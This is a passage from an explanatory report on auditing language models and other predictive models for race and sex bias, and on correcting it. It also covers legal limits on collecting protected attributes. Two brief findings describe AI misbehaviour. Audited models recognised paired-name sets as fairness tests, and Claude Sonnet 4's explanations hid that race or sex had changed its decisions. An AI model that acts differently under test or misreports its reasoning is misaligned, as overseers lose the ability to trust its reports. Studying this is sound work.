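GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. But the model accepted 91% of applicants, rejecting about 10% of those with Black-coded names and about 8% of those with White-coded names. A stricter employer using the same model could see a very different gap. The reversed gaps also matter legally, because Title VII protects White applicants and men as well.

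Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models and suggest post-training as the cause. The evidence for either claim is limited. One model can't represent all those from 2023. An older audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), varied people's demographics across 70 decision scenarios. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists that audit among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities, so at least one model already had this tendency in 2023.

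The models also differ in more than age. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, but only the smaller one had a clear race gap. Researchers could test the post-training explanation by running the audit on the same model before and after post-training, as Sun and colleagues did with word associations.

Because the race and sex gaps are correlated, Gao and colleagues also suggest that a common mechanism shifts models towards both Black and female applicants. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

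The task was also simpler than most real screening. The model saw each advert's employer, job title, location and date, but no job description. With so little to judge an applicant against, the model may have given the name more weight than it would in practice.

### An audit that found no clear differences

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer or larger models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier study of charitable aid by Martin Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage.

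For each of the three domains, the researchers gave each of twelve applications 40 different names. The models rated every application from 1 to 5, separately made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of domain, form of answer and group (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

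A result like this can mean that there is no difference or that the audit was too small to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added differences of known size to the triage rankings and reran their analysis. It recovered 0.48 when they added a difference of 0.50, and 0.19 when they added 0.25. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the margin of error was about 0.15, so they could not have distinguished the difference from zero. The analysis would have caught a large bias but could have missed a small one.

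Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests. As in Huang and Hooker's tolerance rule, a difference counts as negligible only if its whole range lies inside a margin fixed in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran used a 90% range and took their margins from the effects in the charity study, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking.

For Black applicants' hiring ratings, the range reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For the hiring rankings, the difference could have been as large as 0.174 places based on the first results, which were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The researchers collected another 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered the bound to 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first results. For rankings in lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

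An equivalence test provides evidence only against effects at least as large as its margin. The best estimate for hiring was still an advantage of 0.047 rating points for Black-coded names, about half the effect in the charity study. The test makes an advantage of 0.090 points unlikely but is compatible with a smaller one.

In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the race gap across the five models was 0.2 points, with a 95% range within half a point of zero. Gao and colleagues found larger gaps in eight of their 14 models, including Qwen3.5 397B, the only model in both audits. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a gap in one model can disappear in an average of five. It may also matter that there were only twelve hiring applications, since few of them may have been close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision.

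### Order effects and models that recognise the test

An applicant's position in the list mattered about as much as race or sex. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings was 0.049, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that position mattered more. If an auditor always put the White-coded name first, the model could appear to favour White applicants when it only favoured whoever was listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each race equally often in each position.

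The researchers also tested whether the models could tell they were being audited. Some sets contained the same application under four names, one for each race. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what it was for. Given a list of options, the models always chose a test of fairness. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias.

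The models also ranked all four applicants equal in every one of these sets. They did the same when the four otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so equal ranks were a sensible answer to identical applications, whether or not a model would discriminate by race in other cases. An auditor therefore learns nothing about discrimination from these sets, and can't take the ties as evidence of fair treatment or of good behaviour during a test.

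Vohra and Ravikiran took their ranking results from disguised sets instead, in which the four applications differed in quality. Across many sets, each race appeared equally often with strong and weak applications. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models identified only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When the question listed possible purposes, they identified 70% as fairness tests, but they also did so for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so listing that answer evidently prompted the models to choose it.

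With single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used, the models never described the request as a fairness test unprompted. This is some evidence that those results reflect ordinary behaviour. However, the question came after the decision, so it measures how a model describes a request rather than what influenced its decision.

### How the task and the cue change the result

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a paired audit in medicine. US doctors have given minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model could learn this from medical text. The researchers tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient was a man or woman of one of four races. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. The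 models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on painkillers.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points. The results for opioids were less precise, and the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points from the six cases alone.

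Six differences did survive a weaker correction applied to each model separately. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and in each the model either rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, offered Black men an opioid about 10 points more often when it reasoned before answering. No differences survived in prompts where only a name suggested race, which fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models respond more favourably to an open mention of race than to an indirect sign of it.

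The result of a paired test can depend heavily on which cue signals the applicant's sex, as the salary audit by Keita and colleagues shows. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions of their résumés, although Gao and colleagues found that it accepted women 1.85 points more often. The male and female versions in the salary audit also differed in how they described the applicant. When Keita and colleagues held the descriptions fixed, giving the applicant a male name, title and pronouns changed the estimate by −$329 (95% range −$690 to +$20), so the $899 gap is not evidence that the model favours male names.

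A male name, title and pronouns did raise DeepSeek's estimates by $1,208 and Llama's by $1,171. A model may also favor women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, several questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less pay. An employer that tested only the hiring decision would have missed the difference in pay.

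### Errors that produce false findings

Vohra and Ravikiran report an error in their own audit. When they reworded the instructions to check whether the wording mattered, Black-coded names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, because the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those with White-coded names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. An audit that is balanced as a whole can still have this problem in a subsample, so the auditor should check that every group appears equally often with every application in each analysis.

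A single unusual name can also produce what looks like a group effect. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. They used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the model rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, the researchers might have concluded that the model favoured women and minorities. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, but it shows why an audit needs several names per group.

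Random variation can look like discrimination if the auditor only counts changed answers. When Young and Matthews stated the patient's race and sex, Gemma 3 12B's decision about strong opioids differed between a White man and another patient in 19% of comparisons, but two answers to the same prompt differed in 18%. Keita and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest jobs. Its lists for male and female versions of a résumé often differed, but they differed no more than lists for the same version did.

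An artificial prompt can exaggerate a gap. Keita and colleagues sometimes told the models to estimate a salary "based on the name only", although the request still included the whole résumé. This instruction widened the gap between the salaries estimated for men and women in eight of ten combinations of model and role. The result shows that the models can respond to a name, but an employer that asks for an assessment of the whole résumé shouldn't expect a gap of that size.

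### Errors that produce false reassurance

A paired test can miss disparate treatment if the application already contains the answer the model is asked to give. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models copied the number every time, and the other two did so 83% and 61% of the time. Race made almost no difference because the models were hardly assessing the patients. The researchers then replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patients' behaviour. A hiring audit could have the same problem if the résumés included a recruiter's score.

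A test can also miss bias when the model makes the same decision in every case. Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid to every patient in the clinician's cases, so its offers could not reveal a bias against anyone. Similarly, if every applicant in a hiring audit is clearly qualified, a biased model may accept them all. The auditor should include enough borderline applications for a small bias to change some decisions.

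Sometimes the model does not recognise the group that a cue is meant to indicate. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's racial or ethnic group in a sample of the résumés from their study. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8% of the time. Otherwise they usually answered that they couldn't tell. Finding no gap between the Native American and White versions would therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats people it recognises as Native American. A model that passes a test using names can also fail one using other cues, as Törnberg's results for dialect showed.

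Finally, an audit may not cover the system the employer actually uses. Young and Matthews compared a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer with a less compressed version from a commercial service. The service's version recommended the high dose of an opioid about 25 percentage points more often. The race and sex differences didn't change detectably, but a shift that large could change the decision for many applicants or patients. An employer should audit the exact model, settings and prompt it plans to use, and repeat the audit whenever it or its vendor changes one of them.

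## Removing the influence of a protected attribute

When an audit finds that race affects a lender's rates, the developer can change the training data, the inputs or the finished model. In the loan example, a fair clerk would charge *β*₀ − *x*₁, but the actual clerks charged *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z*. A good repair should recover the fair clerk's rule from the actual clerks' rates.

### Correcting labels and dropping features

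The lender could address the cause by correcting the labels. It could ask a panel to set new rates for a sample of old applications with race hidden. If the new rates are fair, ordinary training recovers *β*₀ − *x*₁ whether or not race is an input. But relabelling is expensive, and the panel may share the clerks' bias and guess race from names or addresses. The lender could instead predict repayment, which the clerks don't decide, but it has repayment records only for people who got loans.

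Dropping race is much easier, but in the loan example it leaves 1.28 points of the two-point gap because the model uses postcode as a proxy for race. Dropping postcode as well gives exactly the fair rule, but only because postcode had no legitimate role. Suppose floods make homes in poor postcodes riskier, so that a fair clerk would charge *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. The last row of the table shows the result of training with race and then removing its effect.

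| Repair | Result if postcode is irrelevant | Result if postcode reflects flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fair rule, for comparison | *β*₀ − *x*₁ | *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ |
| Drop race | *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ | *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 1.3*x*₂ |
| Drop race and postcode | *β*₀ − *x*₁ | *β*₀ − *x*₁ |
| Train with race, then remove its effect | *β*₀ − *x*₁ | *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ |

A lender can also limit a proxy while keeping its useful information, for example by replacing the postcode with a flood rating for the address. This requires knowing why each feature matters, which is realistic for ten features but not for several hundred. Together, that many features can also reveal race even after the lender has removed the obvious proxies.

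### Training with race and averaging it out

The method in the last row comes from Grabowicz and colleagues, who call it an interventional mixture. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the features, including race. In the loan example this gives *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z*. Postcode gets no weight, because race already explains the surcharge.
2. For each new applicant, compute the prediction once for every possible value of race, whatever the applicant's own race is.
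3. Average these predictions, using the same weights for every applicant.

As a formula, the new model is

*ŷ*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*, *z*′) *π*(*z*′)

where *f* is the model from the first step, the sum runs over the possible values *z*′, and *π*(*z*′) is the weight on each. With two groups of equal size, the result is

½(*β*₀ − *x*₁ − 1) + ½(*β*₀ − *x*₁ + 1) = *β*₀ − *x*₁

If an applicant's fair interest rate is 7%, the full model would give 6% if the applicant were White and 8% if not, and the mixture of the two gives 7%. The lender can calculate this without knowing the applicant's race.

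The weights must not depend on the applicant. If the lender instead used the racial mix of each postcode as the weights, someone in a wealthy postcode would pay 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2%, the same rate as under the model trained without race.

The lender can choose the weights in two ways. In the marginal mixture, each group's weight is its share of the training data. In the optimal mixture, which Grabowicz and colleagues introduced later, the lender keeps the full model fixed and searches for the weights that give the lowest loss on the training labels. With several protected attributes, both versions average over every combination, such as Black women and White men.

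### What the method guarantees

Grabowicz and colleagues prove that the method works when discrimination is additive, meaning that the labels follow

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *h*(*z*) + noise

where *f*(*x*) is now the fair rule and *h*(*z*) is the same surcharge or discount for everyone in a group. With enough data and a model able to express this rule, training recovers *f*(*x*) + *h*(*z*). Averaging over *z* turns *h*(*z*) into a constant, so the result is the fair rule plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

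The constant may not be zero. If 70% of applicants were White, the average of *h*(*z*) would be −0.4, and everyone would pay 0.4 points less than the fair rate. The lender cannot correct this, because it can't tell from the clerks' rates whether they overcharged one group or undercharged the other. Under quadratic loss, the marginal and optimal mixtures have the same constant. Under absolute loss, which penalises errors in proportion to their size, the optimal mixture uses the median of *h*(*z*) instead of the average. Here the median is −1, so everyone would get the full White discount.

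The proof also relies on data that can separate race from its proxies. In the loan example, postcode doesn't match race for 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants (10%). Their data let the model attribute the surcharge to race rather than postcode. If postcode matched race perfectly, no amount of data would show which of the two the clerks had used.

### When discrimination is not additive

The guarantee does not cover clerks whose bias varies with other features. Suppose they charge non-White applicants two extra points, but only in poor postcodes. The marginal mixture gives the two races equal weight, so everyone in a poor postcode pays one extra point. The optimal mixture uses the weights that best fit the clerks' rates. Since 90% of applicants in poor postcodes are non-White, it puts 90% of the weight on "non-White", and everyone there pays 1.8 extra points, just as they would under a model trained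 without race.

The clerks' average racial gap was 1.8 points. The marginal mixture reduces it to 0.8 points, but the optimal mixture reduces it only to 1.44 because its weights are fitted to discriminatory labels. A developer who finds that the effect of race varies between applicants should therefore compare both versions.

Grabowicz and colleagues tested the optimal mixture beyond the additive case, using neural networks on simulated data with complex, non-linear rules. On 80% of the datasets whose training labels were directly discriminatory, the mixture had lower error against the fair labels than a network trained without the protected attribute.

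### When the features are tainted

An employer's discrimination can also affect the features. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a salary of *x*₁ = *s* + *z*, where *s* is job-related skills and *z* is race, because the employer pays White workers more. Averaging out race in the loan model gives *β*₀ − *x*₁ = *β*₀ − *s* − *z*, so the two-point gap remains, now entirely through salary.

The lender therefore applies the method twice. It first trains a model that predicts salary from skills and race, then averages out race to get a corrected salary of *s*. Next, it uses the corrected salary in the loan model and averages out race again, which gives *β*₀ − *s*.

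This replaces the applicant's actual salary with a prediction, which loses the effect of anything else on salary, such as long hours. A counterfactual version starts from the actual salary and subtracts only the estimated effect of race, so any extra pay from working long hours still counts. To do this, the lender has to know the applicant's race when it makes the decision.

Whether a lender should correct salaries at all is debatable. A borrower repays out of actual income, and a lender that assumes a higher one could grant a loan the borrower can't afford. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that the employer is better placed to correct the salary. Their method doesn't determine which features the protected attribute has affected unfairly; they leave that to the law.

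### Experiments with known and unknown fair labels

A method for removing discrimination should not do harm when the training data contain none. Grabowicz and colleagues simulated 1,000 job applicants whom a fair employer hired on work experience alone. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair than the men. On a scale where 1 matches the best possible model, the optimal mixture scored 1.000, the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues scored 0.328, and a method that restricts differences in selection rates scored 0.179. Methods that equalise group outcomes can reward long hair, which penalises women with short hair.

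To test the repair itself, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise blond hair in photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity images. They first balanced the data by sex and hair colour, which left 5,548 training images, and relabelled half the blond men as "not blond". They also marked each photograph with coloured boxes that encoded the person's sex. For each test image, the network made one prediction with each sex's marking, and the mixture averaged the two.

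The mixture's error on correct labels was close to that of a network trained without the false labels. A network trained on the false labels but without the markings did much worse, especially on blond men, because it could infer sex from features such as face shape. This is good evidence that the method works on complex inputs, though a single relabelling of hair colour is simpler than a decade of hiring decisions.

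The results on real decisions are less informative, because neither dataset has fair labels and so we can't tell which model was closer to fair. The researchers used COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 offenders in Florida, and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The optimal mixture had the highest accuracy on both, and the smallest gap between men and women on the German data, but it performed about as well as dropping the protected attribute.

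In their earlier paper, Grabowicz and colleagues compared the marginal mixture with three other kinds of repair on COMPAS, the German data and census incomes. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute in their decisions or changed the weight on features that correlate with it, and they were significantly less accurate. Whether the smaller gap justifies these drawbacks depends on whether the developer wants equal treatment or equal outcomes.

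### Blocking particular causal paths

Path-specific methods start with a diagram, drawn by the developer, of how race affects a model's decisions. In a loan model, race might affect the interest rate directly, and also indirectly through postcode and through salary. The developer marks which of these paths are unfair and trains the model so that race has no effect along them.

The effect along the direct path, for example, is

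E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))] − E[*Y*(*a*′)]

where *a* and *a*′ are two values of race, *Y* is the rate and *M* is a feature that race affects, such as salary. The first term is the average rate if the lender treated everyone as race *a* but each person had the salary they would have had as race *a*′. The second is the average rate if everyone were of race *a*′ in both respects. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, fit the model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the unfair effect between two limits, usually both zero or close to it. They rewrite the model so that the unfair effect is one of its parameters, which the developer can simply set to zero.

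This requires much stronger assumptions than the mixture does:

- **The diagram is right.** It must include every relevant path, and no unrecorded factor may distort the relationships between race, the other features and the rate.
- **The data can separate the paths.** Suppose neighbourhood affects the rate both directly and through savings, and the developer regards only the direct route as unfair. The calculation then needs each person to have one neighbourhood for the first route and another for the second. Nabi and colleagues explain that even unlimited data can't identify such an effect.
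- **New applicants resemble past ones.** The method trains on old and new applications together, treating the new outcomes as missing. If applications arrive one at a time, the lender has to retrain for each of them.

Someone also has to decide which paths are unfair, and Nabi and colleagues leave this to policymakers, legal experts or the public.

Grabowicz and colleagues object that a path marked as fair can carry any amount of influence. In the loan example, a developer who blocks only the direct path ends up with the same rule as one who drops race. The mixture avoids this because it sets the weight on postcode while race is still in the model.

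They also criticise an earlier path-specific method because it compares everyone with an arbitrary reference group, which makes it less accurate. In the linear example they analyse, the comparison changes every prediction by the same amount, so it affects the general level of rates but not the gap between groups.

### Deleting names and telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that uses a language model could imitate the mixture by submitting each résumé under several names and averaging the scores. Most employers look for a method that takes fewer model runs, such as deleting the name or telling the model to ignore it.

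In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They converted 60 American résumés into a standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, résumés with female names scored an average of 0.162 points higher than those with male names. When the researchers told the models in Japanese to ignore names and gender completely, the gap fell to 0.137 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. They tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

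Deleting the name removed almost the whole effect, which was to be expected because the male and female versions were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain other cues, such as the gendered descriptions in the salary audit by Keita and colleagues. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite research in which hobbies and languages led to bias in anonymised résumés.

The software deleted each name by replacing it with a placeholder marking a private person, and as a side effect GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. An employer that anonymises applications should check that the model still assesses them.

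Instructions not to discriminate can appear to work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement about fairness, on real information technology résumés with names that suggested race and sex. With a simple prompt, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When the prompt also included Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the same instructions failed, and the models favoured Black candidates and, usually by less, women.

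When the researchers deleted the passages about people from varied backgrounds from the culture description, the gaps stayed about the same for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that those passages did not cause them. Asking for a short explanation before each decision largely removed the racial gap, but not when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

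Reading a model's explanations does not reveal that race or sex influenced its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned either.

### Editing a language model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and sex from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The repair works as follows:

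1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to get a direction *u* that represents race. Do the same for sex.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. Whenever the model reads or writes a token, move its activation *v* to that midpoint:

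*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along *u*. If this position averages 4 for White-coded texts and 2 for Black-coded texts, every activation moves to 3. As in the interventional mixture, every applicant gets the same value for race.

The table shows the interview rate of White candidates minus that of Black candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

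| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit also reduced bias when a college was the only cue to race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White university such as Emory. Before the edit, Mistral favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it, the model favoured those from the White universities by 1.0 point. Deleting names would not have removed the original gap. A college may signal more than race, but the edit used only directions learned from other texts about race and sex, which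 suggests that race was a large part of the effect.

Averaging over four instructions makes the repair look more reliable than it is. Karvonen and Marks report that the average remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but an employer uses only one instruction. With one of the four, the edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 points. With another, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 points to 5.4.

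The edit can also change how strict a model is. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 54% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it, while Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 40% to 33%. An employer would have to set its threshold again.

Caution is also warranted because the word-association tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can give more stereotyped answers when it fails to represent race. Karvonen and Marks found that the edit mostly helped in hiring decisions, but they did not test word associations.

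Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can make this edit. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude has to rely on the developer, or on instructing the model to ignore the attribute and deleting it from the input. It also has to retest after each update. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap in OpenAI's models reversed between 2023 and 2024, so a correction for the older model would have widened the gap in the newer one.

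### Collecting the attribute in order to remove it

A lender that wants to average out race has to know the race of the people in its training data. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, where lenders must ask about ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, though applicants may decline to answer. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but that exception was not written for training models.

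In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a company can more easily use them to correct a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring and credit-scoring software. They may process the restricted data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the restricted data, avoid passing it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them.

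Lenders without records of race often estimate it, which makes the mixture less effective. If the estimate comes from postcode alone, it adds no information to postcode, and training cannot separate their effects. Suppose the lender estimates race from surnames, is right 90% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to postcode. The full model then divides the surcharge equally between postcode and estimated race. Averaging out the estimate leaves a weight of about 0.49 on postcode and a racial gap of 0.78 points, compared with 1.28 if the lender had dropped race and none if it had known everyone's race.

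A lender could instead ask a sample of past borrowers to volunteer their race, where the law allows it, since the mixture needs the attribute only for training. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the lender must check that the sample reflects the full range of its applicants. Editing a language model's activations doesn't require collecting this information from real applicants, because the directions for race and sex come from invented texts.

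## Checking whether the correction is itself disparate treatment

After the interventional mixture gives every applicant the same value for race, the two groups may still receive favourable decisions at different average rates. Many developers want these rates to be nearly equal, which is called impact parity. A model can reach impact parity by treating people differently because of their race or sex, which is itself disparate treatment. An employer that corrects its model this way to avoid a lawsuit from women it used to reject may be sued by the men it now rejects.

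### Two ways to reach impact parity

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) measures impact parity in two ways, both based on *q*, the share of a group that the model selects. The Calders-Verwer gap is *q*ₐ − *q*_b, where *a* is the group the model selects more often. The p-% rule requires the ratio *q*_b / *q*ₐ to be at least *p*/100. A model that selects 50% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 60%.

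Setting a different threshold for each group can close a gap in selection rates. Suppose a hiring model estimates each applicant's probability of doing the job well, and the employer hires everyone above 0.5. Men's probabilities range evenly from 0.2 to 1 and women's from 0 to 0.8, so the employer hires 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women. If it instead hires men above 0.6 and women above 0.4, it hires half of each group, which achieves impact parity. But it also rejects a man at 0.55 and hires a woman at 0.45, which violates treatment parity because the threshold depends on the applicant's sex.

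The other way is to use the protected attribute in training but produce a group-blind model. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, explain why a company might prefer this. Separate thresholds require the attribute at the moment of decision, and disparate treatment law may forbid using it then. Their earlier work minimised the usual loss while keeping one extra quantity close to zero:

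−*c* ≤ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) *d*(*x*ᵢ) ≤ *c*

Here *N* is the number of people in the training data, *z̄* is the average of *z*, and *d*(*x*) is how far a person's score lies above or below the threshold. If *c* is zero, the average *d*(*x*) is the same for men and women, so the model tends to select them at similar rates. The finished formula takes only *x*, so the employer never has to enter anyone's sex.

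In the 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues changed the constraint to equalise error rates instead of selection rates. They recommend this when the labels are reliable, because equal selection rates could then mean "reverse-discrimination against qualified candidates". They think equal selection rates make more sense when the labels record unreliable past decisions.

### Why separate thresholds cost the least accuracy

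Lipton and colleagues prove that no other method reaches a given level of impact parity with higher accuracy than group-specific thresholds. Let *d* be 1 if the employer hires an applicant and 0 if not, and let *p* be the probability that the applicant is qualified, given *x* and *z*. Then

accuracy = 1 − E[*y*] + 2E[*d*(*p* − ½)]

The employer can change only the last term. Once it has fixed the share of each group to hire, it maximises that term by hiring the people with the highest *p* in each group, which is what separate thresholds do. A group-blind model that hires the same shares but different people must reject someone and hire a member of the same group with a lower *p*.

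In the example, equalizing hiring rates changes the decision for the 12.5% of men who score between 0.5 and 0.6 and the 12.5% of women who score between 0.4 and 0.5. The new decisions are right 45% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the old ones, so overall accuracy falls by 1.25 percentage points.

Separate thresholds also never reverse the ranking of two people in the same group, and the employer can choose them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a job they would have got under the original model.

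The proof assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, but in practice the employer has to estimate them. It also measures accuracy against the labels, so if the labels are biased, a measured loss of accuracy may not be a real one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the rearrest records in COMPAS, the Florida dataset on reoffending, exaggerate racial differences in risk, so a fairness constraint can make predictions more accurate. But they also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, which makes it hard to check how accurate any corrected model is.

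### When a group-blind model does the same thing

Suppose the other features reveal the protected attribute completely, so that *z* = *g*(*x*) for some function *g*. Any rule that uses *z* then has an exact copy that doesn't:

*f*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) = *f̃*(*x*)

The census data include a column that lists married people as "husband" or "wife", which almost always identifies their sex. A lender that wants to approve women who score above 0.4 and men who score above 0.6 could instead apply those thresholds to wives and husbands. It would make almost the same decisions about married applicants, yet its model would satisfy treatment parity. Lipton and colleagues argue that the second rule should be as legally suspect as the first.

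If the model is flexible enough, constrained training will produce such a rule even if no developer writes it deliberately, because it is the most accurate way to meet the constraint. Developers also have an incentive to add features that reveal sex but have nothing to do with the job, since these make the constraint easier to meet.

Few datasets fully reveal a protected attribute. When a dataset reveals it only partly, a constrained model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

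### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants, in an experiment similar to one Grabowicz and colleagues used later. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11. The women also had longer hair, but the employer had ignored hair length and hired on experience alone. Under the simulation's formula, an applicant with 9 years of experience had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 11 years had about an 88% chance.

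| Model | Accuracy | Women's hiring rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.96 | 26% |
| Constrained and group-blind | 0.74 | 105% |

The constrained model, trained with the earlier method of Zafar and colleagues, reached near-equal hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although the unconstrained model would have hired them. Several long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs. Long-haired women gained most, and short-haired men lost out even if they had far more experience than the people hired in their place.

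Hair length explains only part of the lost accuracy. With the best pair of separate thresholds for men and women, the employer in this simulation could equalise the hiring rates at an accuracy of about 0.80. So roughly 16 of the 22 points are lost by equalising the rates when one group has much less experience, and about 6 by having to guess who is a woman. Separate thresholds would also reject experienced men, but they would not reject any woman whom the unconstrained model hired.

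The researchers then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The remaining features predicted sex poorly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the constrained model mostly helped applicants whose country and interests made them look female, many of whom were men. It turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose applications looked male.

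Because the proxies were weak, the constrained model could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with accuracy less than one point lower.

The researchers also compared the methods on five public datasets. The table shows one group's selection rate as a share of the other's. For the last column, the researchers set the thresholds to match the constrained model's accuracy.

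| Prediction | Protected attribute | Unconstrained | Constrained and group-blind | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

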